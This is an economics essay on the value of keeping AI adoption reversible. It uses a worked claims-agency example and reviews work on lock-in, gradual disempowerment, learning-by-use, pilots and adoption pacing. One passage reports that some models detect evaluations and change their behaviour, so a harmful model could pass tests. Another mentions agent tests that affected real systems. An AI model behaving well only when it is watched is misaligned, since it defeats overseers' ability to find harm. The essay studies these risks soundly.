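(The first row assumes, as before, that trials elsewhere show within the year whether the system is good.)

The agency loses 39.9 on the 81st conversion. Each later conversion is a real gain of 0.1, because the agency has already lost the ability to reverse. An auditor who later reviews the last 20 conversions will see paperwork that looks the same for all of them, although 19 were sound decisions and one was very bad.

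An official who notices the problem may make the opposite mistake. If she spreads the loss of 40 evenly over 100 offices, each conversion appears to lose 0.4 and gain 0.1, so she approves none. The agency gets 80 when it could have had 88.

Telling the offices about the threshold may not be enough if they decide at the same time. Let q be the chance that exactly 19 other offices hold out, so that one office's choice determines whether the agency can go back. An office that cares only about its own claims would lose a hundredth of the 40, or 0.4, so it converts if q is below 25 percent. The agency would lose all 40, so it wants the office to hold out if q is above 0.25 percent. If q is between those figures, the office will convert against the agency's wishes even if it fully understands the situation.

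### A reserve, a cap or a charge

The agency could choose 20 offices and keep them on the old process for the year. This reserve costs 2 and protects against a loss of 200, so it is worth having if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one percentage point. The agency can decide this without a precise estimate of the odds, but it needs to know how many trained officers returning to the old process would take. It also needs to know whether the chosen offices have enough officers who can do all the work done elsewhere, including disability claims.

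In practice, nobody is likely to know that the minimum is 20. Suppose every number from 1 to 40 is equally likely. Each conversion after the 60th has a 1 in 40 chance of ending the agency's ability to go back, so it brings an expected loss of 1 for a gain of 0.1. The agency should therefore stop at 60 offices, which is worth 86, compared with an expected 68 for converting 80. It loses only 2 if it holds back 20 offices too many, but almost 40 if it holds back one too few.

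The reserve also costs money for as long as the agency keeps it. In the example, the agency knows after a year that the system is good and can safely convert everyone. But a real vendor keeps changing its system, and a later version may be harmful. If the reserve costs 2 a year, the agency should keep it beyond the first year only if the chance of a new harm of the same size that the reserve would let it undo is more than 1 percent each year.

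Under a cap, the agency would let any 80 offices convert and refuse the rest. Somebody would have to keep an accurate count and have the authority to turn down further requests. The eager offices would convert first, and those left might not have the best officers. If some offices gained much more than others from converting, the agency could let offices trade their places under the cap. The offices with the least to gain would then stay unconverted, and the agency would not need to know what each one gained.

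A charge requires the most knowledge, even for a single agency, which has to know the threshold, how many offices have already converted, and the value of being able to go back. For the whole handover, the correct charge was the quasi-option value of 40. Here the irreversible step is the 81st conversion, so that office should face the full 40 and the first 80 should pay nothing. If the agency instead charged each of the last 20 offices 2, an office that gained 3 from converting would pay the charge and convert, and the agency would lose the quasi-option value of 40.

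A charge works better when nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. If the minimum is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 40, the agency can charge 1, the expected loss, for each conversion after the 60th. An office that gains more than 1 would pay and convert, and the agency would be better off on average. With a sharp threshold, a small error in the charge can be very costly, so a reserve or a cap is safer.

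### Reactors, gasoline cars and railway gauges

The agency has a head who could order a count, but there may be nobody to order one across separate agencies. Each agency might convert all its offices, assuming it could hire trained officers from the others if things went wrong. If they all do this, none of them will have any left.

Historians and economists call it "lock-in" when early choices make a technology hard to replace, even after people come to prefer another. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses reactor designs to illustrate a theory of how this happens. If a technology improves as people adopt it, an early lead can grow until it dominates the market, even if it is inferior to the others.

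*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) draws on Cowan's history of nuclear reactors. After the Second World War, engineers could build reactors with either ordinary "light" water or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. But the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water, and private companies then invested in the same design for power stations. It improved while the alternatives lagged behind, and it became nearly universal outside Canada.

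Gans's other example is the car. In the early twentieth century, some cars had electric motors and others had gasoline engines, and gasoline became the standard. People have known for decades that gasoline cars pollute more, but many drivers have switched to electric cars only recently.

Some harmful technologies have been easier to abandon than gasoline. The chemist Thomas Midgley invented both the refrigerant freon, which damaged the ozone layer, and the lead additive that stopped engines from knocking. Governments forced a switch away from both, although the replacements cost more at the time, and regulation also encouraged the research that made the replacements practical. These switches were probably easier because refrigerators and cars could stay much as they were while one chemical changed, whereas giving up gasoline means replacing the engines, the filling stations and much of the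 car industry.

These histories are weak evidence of how often lock-in happens, because people chose them as examples of it. The slow return of electric cars may partly reflect how poor their batteries were, and nobody knows how good heavy-water reactors would have become with the same investment. Lock-in can also be useful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks, and how the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped replace more than twenty incompatible gauges with one. Some railways lost money, but trains could then run on other companies' lines.

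AI shares some of these features. It attracts investment because people already use it, and the investment makes it harder for alternatives to compete. Jedlička expects that early decisions about training data, model design and the rules developers give their models will leave lasting traces, which he calls "foundational imprints", in later systems.

A model, however, is much easier to replace than a reactor. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, and an agency that dislikes its claims system may be able to buy another within months. The decision to do without trained people is therefore the one most likely to become locked in. Heavy-water reactor technology merely fell behind when it was neglected, but a workforce shrinks as its members retire and nobody trains their successors.

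That makes one of Gans's conclusions less reassuring than it first appears. In his model, two technologies improve in steps, and either may turn out to be harmful. The harm outweighs a technology's benefit after one step, but not after two. Society can prepare for bad news by funding the neglected technology, so that switching is easy, or by "doubling down" on the leading one, so that it is worth keeping even if it does harm.

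For the agency, doubling down would mean improving the system until its worst outcome was tolerable. If the bad outcome were a loss of 5 instead of 200, the reserve would cost 2 and avoid an expected loss of only 1, so the agency shouldn't keep it. But in Gans's basic model, improving the technology doesn't change the size of the harm. A more capable claims system might even do more damage when it goes wrong, because officers would trust it with harder cases.

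Gans also finds that making people pay for harm after it happens often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Such liability works badly for the offices because nobody can tell afterwards which conversion was decisive. If the agency divided the loss equally, each office would expect to pay 0.4, so it would still convert whenever q was below 25 percent. Making every office liable for the full loss would give the right incentive, but few offices could pay $200 million.

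### Whether anyone would go back

Twenty trained offices are useful only if the person who can order a return would do it. Let e be the chance that she would, if she knows about the harm and can undo it. Being able to go back is worth 40e. (If noticing the harm and undoing it are also uncertain, e multiplies the rollback rate.) If she does nothing, the last 20 offices convert as well, so converting 80 now is worth 48 + 40e.

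The reserve costs only 2, so it is justified if e is above 5 percent. Waiting for conclusive trials is worth 80, so converting 80 offices now is better than waiting only if e is above 80 percent.

This comparison assumes that officials who waited would reject a bad system, but they might not. If they would reject it with probability d, waiting is worth 40 + 40d and is better than converting 80 offices only if d exceeds e by more than 0.2. An official who thinks her agency is too weak to resist a vendor therefore has an argument for delay only if she also has reason to think the agency will be weaker after the handover than before it.

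By then the head of the agency has publicly backed the system, the savings are already in the budget, and the staff who might have complained have gone. Staff at Commonwealth Bank could object through their union, but a few years later the bank would have had no such staff left.

The chance of going back, e, may also fall with each office that converts. Each conversion gains 0.1, so it is worth making only if it lowers e by less than a quarter of a percentage point. If each conversion lowers e by half a point, then after 80 conversions e is 60 percent and the plan is worth 72, so the agency should have waited.

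### Losing the means and the incentive

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something like this could happen to whole societies. They think people could permanently lose their influence over economies, states and culture through ordinary improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover or any AI system that seeks power. Most of the shifts would be small, and the people making them would be following local incentives, as the offices do.

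People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions need them, and so have to treat them reasonably well. Kulveit's later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, summarizes the argument as the claim that societies serve human interests mostly because humans are useful to them. Wages make up about 60 percent of US national income, for example, and consumers buy about 70 percent of what the economy produces. If AI does most of the work, workers lose both their wages and the ability to threaten a strike.

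States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed mainly AI companies might behave the same way. Governments also have to worry that police and soldiers will refuse orders. An automated security force would remove that worry and could detect protests before they grew.

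The rentier-state argument describes a weaker incentive to go back, which in the claims example means a lower e. Other parts of the argument concern the means of going back. People stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, and firms stop paying to teach them, so trained staff may dwindle even before the machines are good enough. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complicated for anyone to challenge without another AI system.

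The obvious remedies may weaken human control elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to everyone, people keep an income but come to depend on the state just as it depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more people will try to get around it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind. They also want governments to measure the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A cap on the agency's offices would need a similar count.

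The evidence for such a decline consists of mechanisms and historical parallels, which show that it is possible but not how likely it is. The rentier states are the most useful parallel, but they are weak evidence about established democracies. Governments already support many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. But those people can vote, and most have relatives who work, so their treatment isn't conclusive evidence of what would happen if almost nobody worked.

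### Replies to the argument

In the Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), an economics blogger questions whether humans were ever in control. Any individual would be helpless if society united against him, but people rarely collude on that scale. The blogger sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude either, and thinks cheap copies of advanced models will keep power widely spread.

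Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on each institution separately finding people less useful, not on AI systems colluding. But spreading out power still matters, because countries that adopt AI slowly keep trained people and working institutions that others could learn from, much like the 20 offices. Adoption is also harder to count across separate countries, or to stop at a cap, so whether decentralization helps depends on whether the slow adopters can stay slow.

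*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes and the longest reply, accepts that AI may concentrate power in few hands but doubts that everyone would lose it. It argues that people would receive the income AI systems produced because they own capital, and that the few dozen people who lead the main states and AI companies could agree to stop before losing control. The critic guesses that all humans being disempowered while AI systems do what people intend is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

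Kulveit answered in the comments that a person may be formally in charge without having real control. The British government does many things in the name of the king, who has little say in them. Owning shares may be similar, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Another commenter objected that English kings had resisted losing their power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and their successors gave up more power with those examples in mind. If so, today's leaders would probably notice and resist too, which supports the critic.

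Even if the critic is right about the leaders, the option may be worth little to everyone else. If only a few people keep the power to reverse course, they will use it when the harm reaches them. At the agency, the managers hold that power, but the claimants bear most of the loss from wrongful refusals. For the claimants, e is the chance that the managers would act on their behalf, and concentrated power could make that chance low.

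The critic also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it begins, have AI to help them, and have every reason to act if they are all losing power. Like Rinehart's case for delaying AI laws, this depends on what people can still do after the wait. The argument is persuasive if the early signs are clear while institutions still need people, but weak if people become less able to act as they understand the problem better. The critic imagines one way that could happen, in which people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing and dismiss warnings as attacks on their side.

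Jedlička criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. New technologies have often provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who won rules on AI after striking in 2023. He notes that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals and so may be better at organizing. He also expects people who depend on AI for their living to defend it as a bloc. Displaced workers would raise e, while people who depend on AI would lower it, and this second group will grow as adoption spreads. Resistance is also easier to predict than its success, and the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived.

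The critic's last objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a system that served their interests might govern better than they do. For the agency, this is the good outcome worth 100, and nobody should pay to reverse it. But people would need to know they had such a system before giving up the ability to withdraw, and if they give it up office by office, nobody has to check whether they do.

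An agency can learn something about its chances of returning to the old process by rehearsing the return. If five converted offices went back for a month, the agency would lose about $42,000 of first-year benefit and find out whether their officers could still do the work. It would learn much less about whether its managers would order a return when the savings from all 80 offices were at stake.

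## Finding out whether harm shows up in tests or only in use

Waiting is worth 80 to the claims agency only because trials elsewhere expose a harmful system within the year. Some harm may not appear in any trial, because it depends on how real claimants and officers respond to the system. If the agency can learn about the harm only by using the system, it learns nothing by waiting a year. Waiting is then worth 40 and acting now 50, so the delay loses 10.

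Freeman raised this case against Arrow and Fisher, and in it the source of the information matters as much as the amount. Information about harm can arrive with time or testing, without wide use (learning by waiting), or only when people use the system (learning by use).

The agency can also learn by use on a small scale. It can hand over the claims in 10 offices, leave the other 90 as they are, and decide about the rest after a year. The pilot brings in 1 in the first year, a tenth of the full benefit, and the agency can restore the 10 offices because the other 90 still have trained staff. Let s be the chance that the pilot reveals the harm if the system is harmful. Waiting for a trial that catches a share p of harmful systems is worth 40 + 40p, so the pilot, which also earns 1, is worth

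1 + 40 + 40s = 41 + 40s

A pilot is better than converting every office now if s, the share of harmful systems it catches, is more than 0.225. A pilot that catches all of them is worth 81. One that catches a tenth is worth 45, which is less than converting every office now.

### Gans's model of learning by use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that whether AI adoption should slow down depends on how regulators learn about harm. He was replying partly to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, in which Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) favored gradual adoption, using a model where society learns about harm as time passes. Gans instead assumes that harm can show only after somebody uses the technology.

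He set out the mathematics in a 2024 review draft of the paper. A planner chooses what share of an economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and full adoption then also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner multiplies second-period amounts by a discount factor δ. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability x, the share that adopted it. The planner is therefore certain to discover any harm after full adoption and cannot discover it if no one adopts.

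Take b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.2. These numbers are only an illustration. If the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption at the start is best, and it is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b = 1 − 0.8 + 0.72 = 0.92

The first period brings 0.2 on average. In the second, the planner keeps the technology only if it has proved harmless.

If adoption is irreversible, whoever adopts in the first period is stuck with the technology in the second. The planner can still protect everyone else, so starting with a share x is worth

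(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμx(1 − x)(d − b)

The first part is what the planner would get without learning anything. The second part is what learning saves. With probability μx the technology is harmful and the planner finds out, and the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted then avoids a net loss of d − b. The saving is largest when x is one half, because learning requires some people to use the technology and is useful only if others have not adopted it yet. Here the planner should go somewhat above one half, since each use also pays 0.2 on average in the first period. The best share is

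x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)] / [2δμ(d − b)] = 0.74/1.08 ≈ 0.69

This is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for adopting everything at once. The planner should pay at most 0.49, the difference between 0.92 and 0.43, to be able to reverse adoption. That is nearly half of what full adoption brings in one period.

The answer changes with the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Best share to start with, if reversible | Best share to start with, if irreversible | Value of being able to reverse |
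|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt fully if the chance of harm were below 25 percent and otherwise not at all. When adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes an optimistic planner more cautious but can make a slightly pessimistic one bolder. When adoption is reversible, learning by use never makes a planner more cautious. The planner should then adopt a technology that loses money on average in the first period, as long as the chance of harm is below about 39 percent, to find out whether it is worth keeping.

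Three formulas in the review draft differ from the ones that follow from its own assumptions. For reversible adoption, solving the model gives a cutoff of (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is the 39 percent. The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which raises the cutoff to 61 percent. A planner using that cutoff would adopt fully at a 50 percent chance of harm, where full adoption has an expected loss of 0.55. The draft's formula for the best irreversible share gives 0.94 instead of 0.69, and starting with 0.94 is worth only 0.40. The third formula gives the highest chance of harm at which a planner should begin irreversible adoption. The draft puts it at about 33 percent, where a planner who had seen no harm would still want to expand. But she must also expect to gain by starting, and she does only up to about 29 percent. The first two look like misprints, and none of the three affects the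 direction of Gans's conclusions.

Under his assumptions, the claims agency's chance of noticing harm equals the share of offices it converts, and a converted office can never go back. If the agency converts a share x now, it gains 10x in the first year and expects 80 from a good system. A harmful system costs 200 if nobody notices and 200x if somebody does. The plan is worth 40 + 50x − 40x², which is highest at 62 or 63 offices, where it is worth 55.6. If every office could go back, the agency should convert all 100, and the plan would be worth 90.

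Gans also considers "lab learning," in which a test reveals harm without anyone adopting the technology. If a test catches a share λ of harmful technologies, waiting for it is worth 0.18 + 0.54λ with the numbers above. This is better than irreversibly adopting the technology in 69 percent of the economy only if λ is above 0.47. Waiting for even a perfect test is worth 0.72, less than the 0.92 from adopting at once and reversing if necessary. When adoption is reversible, the planner has no reason to hold back for a test, because the technology can be used while the test is running.

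Spending to limit the damage makes both learning and reversibility less valuable. If better support for the people affected cut d from 4 to 3, the planner should adopt fully at once in either case, and the ability to reverse would be worth 0.36 instead of 0.49. Governments that build strong safety nets for displaced workers would therefore have less reason to pay for reversibility.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper for general readers, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. It concludes that slowing AI down makes little sense in such cases, but adds that irreversibility complicates this. That qualification deserves more weight, because with the numbers above, a planner who is optimistic about AI and can learn only by use should still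 keep nearly a third of the economy from adopting it if adoption is irreversible. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans advises running small experiments that reveal harm while people can still limit the damage.

### How much a small pilot can reveal

A small pilot is often much more likely to reveal harm than its share of offices would suggest. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models the chance of discovery as rising steeply at first and then levelling off. Testing on n people reveals the harm with probability (n/κ)ᵅ, where κ is the number that makes discovery certain and α is between 0 and 1. Applied to offices, with κ at 100 and α at one half, this gives a ten-office pilot a 32 percent chance of revealing the harm. The pilot is then worth 53.6, and the agency should run it. If the chance instead equalled the share of offices converted, s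 would be only 0.1, which is too low to justify the pilot.

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the type of harm. Suppose the system wrongly refuses one valid claim in 1,000, and these errors are independent. Officers who recheck 3,000 valid claims then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, and ten offices might supply that many claims in a few weeks. But some harm depends on what large numbers of people do once every office uses the system. Advisers may learn which phrases get a claim approved, or an appeals tribunal that could handle the mistakes of ten offices may be overwhelmed by those of a hundred. The pilot could run perfectly without revealing either problem.

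Gans makes a similar point about laboratory tests, which can find a system's direct effects but not the effects of everyone adjusting to it. His example is a new social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but gradually changes how people behave. A pilot has the same limitation to a lesser degree, because its participants mostly deal with people outside it.

Pilots also do harm of their own. Suppose each converted office has a 10 percent chance of exposing a harmful system during the year. Suppose too that a harmful system does damage of 1 in each office that nobody can repair, in addition to the losses the agency avoids by going back. Each office in the pilot then loses 0.2 on average and gains 0.1, so a pilot of n offices is worth

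40 + 40(1 − 0.9ⁿ) − 0.1n

The best pilot size is about 35 offices, which is worth 75.5. Pilots of 20 and 50 offices are worth 73 and 75, so the agency doesn't need to get the size exactly right, though a pilot of 10 is worth only 65. Without the lasting damage, a larger pilot would always be better, up to 80 offices, the largest size at which the agency can still go back.

A pilot also has to last long enough for harm to appear. The Polish doctors seemed to lose skill over months, and some harm might take years. Each extra year of the ten-office pilot earns another 1 but postpones a good system, which loses 8 on average. A pilot that was certain to reveal the harm but needed three years would be worth 67. At five years it would be worth 53, barely more than converting everything at once, and at six years it would be worth less than immediate conversion. A one-year pilot of a system whose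 harm takes three years to appear is worth only 41, and it would look like a success to an official who didn't know about the delay.

The agency could lower s further by picking the ten offices at random. The first volunteers are likely to be the best-run offices, whose officers correct the system's mistakes before anybody counts them. A random ten are more likely to show how the system would do in the other 90.

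### Limited testing, then a decision

The agency decides for itself whether to run a pilot, but a company that sells an AI system to the public might not run one, or might run one on too many people. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approach for a regulator to use when nobody knows how harmful a system is and the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

1. If the expected benefit of the system exceeds the expected harm to everyone, the regulator allows full release. If not, it allows the developer to test the system on a limited number of users.
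2. After the test, the regulator compares expected benefit and harm again, using the results. It then approves full release or makes the developer withdraw the system.

The size of the test depends on Λ, the expected later gain from knowing whether to release the system divided by the expected loss from letting one more person use it now. If α is one half and only a test on everyone is sure to be informative, the regulator should test on a share of the population equal to (Λ/2)², which is 9 percent when Λ is 0.6. A developer that ignores most of the harm to others and is optimistic about the rest might have a Λ of 1.2 and would test on 36 percent. A developer may therefore run a test without any law requiring it and still expose four times as many people as it should.

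Economists usually prefer to tax harm, so that whoever causes it takes it into account. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but fails if they disagree. Suppose a vendor must pay for the whole loss of 200 if the claims system proves harmful. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20 percent and expects a bill of 40. The vendor puts it at 2 percent, expects a bill of 4, and goes ahead with a release that the regulator considers a bad risk. Limited liability weakens the tax further, because a bankrupt company can't pay.

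The regulator could instead charge in advance and add an amount that corrects for the vendor's optimism. But only the vendor knows how optimistic it is, and it could lower the charge by claiming to be more worried than it is. A limit on the number of users works whatever the vendor believes, though the regulator must be able to judge benefits and harms reasonably well. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the vendor's optimism was correct, the best policy in their model would hold back a good system.

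The results also depend on being able to withdraw the system. The paper concludes that if release is irreversible, the regulator should approve or forbid it at once. It reaches this conclusion by giving the second period no weight, so learning has no value. That is too simple for the agency's case. The agency's full handover is irreversible and has a positive NPV, so a regulator following the special case would approve it, for a value of 50. But the agency can still undo a ten-office test, which is worth 61 when s is 0.5.

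Regulators already use versions of the two-stage rule. The UK Financial Conduct Authority opened the first "regulatory sandbox" in 2016, letting financial companies try new products under supervision with temporary relief from some rules. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reports that more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes by the early 2020s. It also reports the view that they work best when the rules are uncertain, the potential for innovation is high, and live testing teaches regulators something that consultations and ordinary pilots can't easily provide. American and German authorities use a similar approach for self-driving vehicles, and the European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes.

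The number of sandboxes shows that regulators like them, but it's weak evidence that they catch harm. The comparison with finance is also limited, because someone who tries a new payment app in a sandbox has usually chosen to, while a person who claims benefits at a pilot office can't easily go to another one. The agency should therefore offer pilot claimants a quick review by an officer, which would limit the harm and help reveal it.

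Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that companies would hold back a release to learn about the risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026. It shows that a developer may choose limited testing voluntarily, but one case can't show how often developers would do so or whether they would stop if the results were bad.

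### Piloting to build skill

A pilot can be worth running even if it reveals nothing about harm. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a firm that expects AI to keep improving. It can deploy a system now, wait for a better one, or run a small pilot and decide later. Deploying now brings in income immediately, but the firm pays a large setup cost it can't recover, and its system may benefit from only part of later improvements. Waiting avoids the cost, but the firm learns nothing about how to use AI in its own work. A pilot lets the firm learn this while leaving it free to deploy later.

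In his main example, deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12, and the firm expects AI to be 1.8 times as capable in the next period. A pilot raises the firm's own skill at using AI from 0.8 to 1.2. If a system installed now would capture 20 percent of the later improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014, and deploying loses 0.098, so the firm should pilot. Waiting would be the better choice if the pilot cost more than about 0.22.

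If the installed system would capture 80 percent of the improvement, for example because new models are easy to swap in, deploying is worth 0.358 and the firm should do it at once. The two choices are worth the same if the system would capture about 48 percent. That threshold rises to about 73 percent if the firm expects AI to become 2.4 times as capable. Faster progress makes AI more valuable, but it can also be a reason to delay full deployment, because the firm doesn't want to be stuck with an old system.

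Tewari also finds that greater uncertainty about progress makes both waiting and piloting more valuable but doesn't change the value of deploying now, which depends on average progress. The pilot is better than waiting only if the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, and it becomes the best choice if that skill is valuable enough. Skill that a firm can gain only in full production favors deploying now.

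These results come from a model with illustrative numbers, and Tewari has no data on firms. He discloses that he works for an investment firm that specializes in AI and may hold investments that the subject affects. His case for piloting also assumes that a firm knows in advance how much it will learn, and his model leaves out harm to outsiders.

The claims agency should assess the two benefits separately. If staff in the ten pilot offices learn how to organize the handover, and this raises the later gain from a good system from 100 to 105, the pilot is worth another 4 on average, and the agency should run it if s is above 0.125. But if the pilot is designed only to train staff, s may be close to zero, and the agency should not treat a smooth year as evidence that the system is safe. Tewari recommends deciding before a pilot starts which results would lead to full deployment and which would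 end it. The second decision is more important for an agency worried about harm, because its managers will be reluctant to abandon a project they have just learned to run.

### Which harms tests of AI can reveal

Whether the agency needs a pilot depends on what it can find out without one. It could run the system on last year's claims and compare the results with its officers' decisions, without affecting any claimant. This would reveal many wrong refusals. It would not show what claimants do after a refusal, and it could miss some of the system's errors where officers had made the same ones.

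AI companies have begun to do something similar. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which OpenAI replays real users' conversations using a new model before releasing it, to discover new kinds of misbehavior and estimate how often they would occur. Because the conversations are a representative sample of actual use, the test's coverage depends mostly on how many conversations the company replays and how well its checks recognize misbehavior.

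A test can miss a fault because it replays too few conversations or because its checks can't detect the fault. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. The company has to replay about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If its checks detect the fault only half the time, it needs about 600,000. If they can't detect the fault at all, replaying more conversations won't help. OpenAI's release checks for the GPT-4o update didn't test for flattery, so replaying more conversations would have helped only if somebody had noticed the flattery in them.

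A forum post about the method reports that it has already exposed blind spots in traditional tests and informed release decisions, but describes it as a complement to those tests. The real conversations in the sample were with an older model. If a new one can do more, users will ask it for things the sample doesn't include. A replayed conversation also ends with the model's reply, so it can't show whether someone then followed bad medical advice.

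*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that the prompts in written tests can be narrow, unrepresentative, or recognizable as tests. Recognizable prompts are a problem because some models can tell when they are being evaluated and change their behavior, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Repeating the tests wouldn't expose a harmful model that behaves well whenever it is tested. The OpenAI method avoids most of the clues that reveal a test because it uses real conversations.

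Only the company that runs a model has its users' private conversations. An agency or regulator that wants to check the company's results needs another source, and Sheahan and Carroll examine whether public chat data could be that source. Public data would let outsiders test a model without waiting for the company, but people who agree to share their conversations may use AI differently from everyone else.

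Some failures have appeared only after people started using a system. In July 2026 OpenAI described incidents that led it to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks. It then built new tests from those failures, and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. So tests can be built to catch harm that was first found in use, at least in later models. This supports starting with a small group, because the first users provide examples for improving the next round of tests. The evidence is the company's own account, and the same tests may be poor at finding new kinds of failure.

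Tests can also cause harm, since some tests of AI agents in 2026 affected real systems outside the test. The agency should therefore ask what a trial could damage before assuming it is safe. Running the system on copies of old claims, with no connection to the payment system, is much safer than letting it handle live ones.

The agency can also run a test and a pilot in the same year. Suppose half of harmful claims systems would fail a test on old claims, and the other half do harm that appears only in use. The test alone makes waiting worth 60. If the agency also runs the ten-office pilot, and the pilot catches half of the harmful systems that pass the test, the two together are worth 71. The agency could then pay up to 11 to set up and monitor the pilot. If the pilot catches none of them, it adds only 1, which its offices earn in the first year.

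## Setting the pace of AI adoption across an economy

A government that wants to pace AI adoption has to consider every sector at once, including banks, schools and hospitals, and the possible harm is far greater in some than in others. Acemoglu and Lensman calculated the best pace, assuming that society learns about harm by waiting. Their answer depends heavily on how easily each sector could reverse its adoption.

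### Sectors that may be unable to switch back

In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one. Both improve every year, but the new one improves faster. The new technology may also lead to a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has a constant chance λ of happening each year.

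After a disaster, a sector suffers damage for as long as it keeps using the new technology. It wants to return to the old one, but with probability η it can't. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to withdraw language models even after learning that they harm students. In this model, everybody notices a disaster, so η is 1 minus the rollback rate.

μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. Each quiet year lowers μ, because a coming disaster might have struck by then. If μ starts at 20 percent and a coming disaster strikes at a rate λ of 5 percent a year, μ falls to 13 percent after ten quiet years and to 5 percent after thirty.

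A planner who cares about the whole economy should move a sector to the new technology if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The old technology produces Qₒ a year, growing at rate gₒ, and the new one produces αQₙ a year, growing at rate gₙ. The damage after a disaster is δQₙ a year. The present value of receiving a yearly amount forever is that amount divided by the difference between the discount rate, ρ, and the amount's growth rate.

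The left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, and the bracket is the loss if that happens. This loss is the output of the old technology, which the sector can no longer return to, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

Suppose a sector's old technology produces 100 a year and the new one produces 120, after thirty years without a disaster. The discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows at 2 percent and the new one at 2.6 percent, and η is one half. The chance of becoming trapped this year is then about 0.13 percent. If the damage would be twice the new technology's output, a trapped sector would lose about 13,600, so the expected loss is 18. This is less than the gain of 20 from using the new technology this year, so the sector should switch. If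 the damage would be three times the output, the expected loss is 29 and the sector should wait.

The claims agency made the same kind of comparison when it weighed its first-year benefit against the expected loss it could not undo.

### Forty years or almost sixty

Acemoglu and Lensman chose values for the model's parameters in their 2023 working paper. They set the old technology's growth at 2 percent, the trend in rich economies, and the discount rate at 4 percent. For the new technology's growth they tried 2.6 and 3.8 percent, based on a McKinsey forecast of how much AI and other automation might add to American growth. They assumed that the two technologies start equally good, that if a disaster is coming it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and that half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to switch back. They also assumed that damage ranges evenly across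 sectors from one to five times output.

The calibration uses a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms as well. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

This table gives the best share of sectors to have switched by each year if no disaster has happened. The values are recalculated from their formula.

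| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | Growth 2.6%, η = 0.5 | Growth 2.6%, η = 0.25 | Growth 3.8%, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 22% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 73% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 100% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 2.6 percent and with η at one half, no sector should switch until about year 18, and the last should switch at about year 43.

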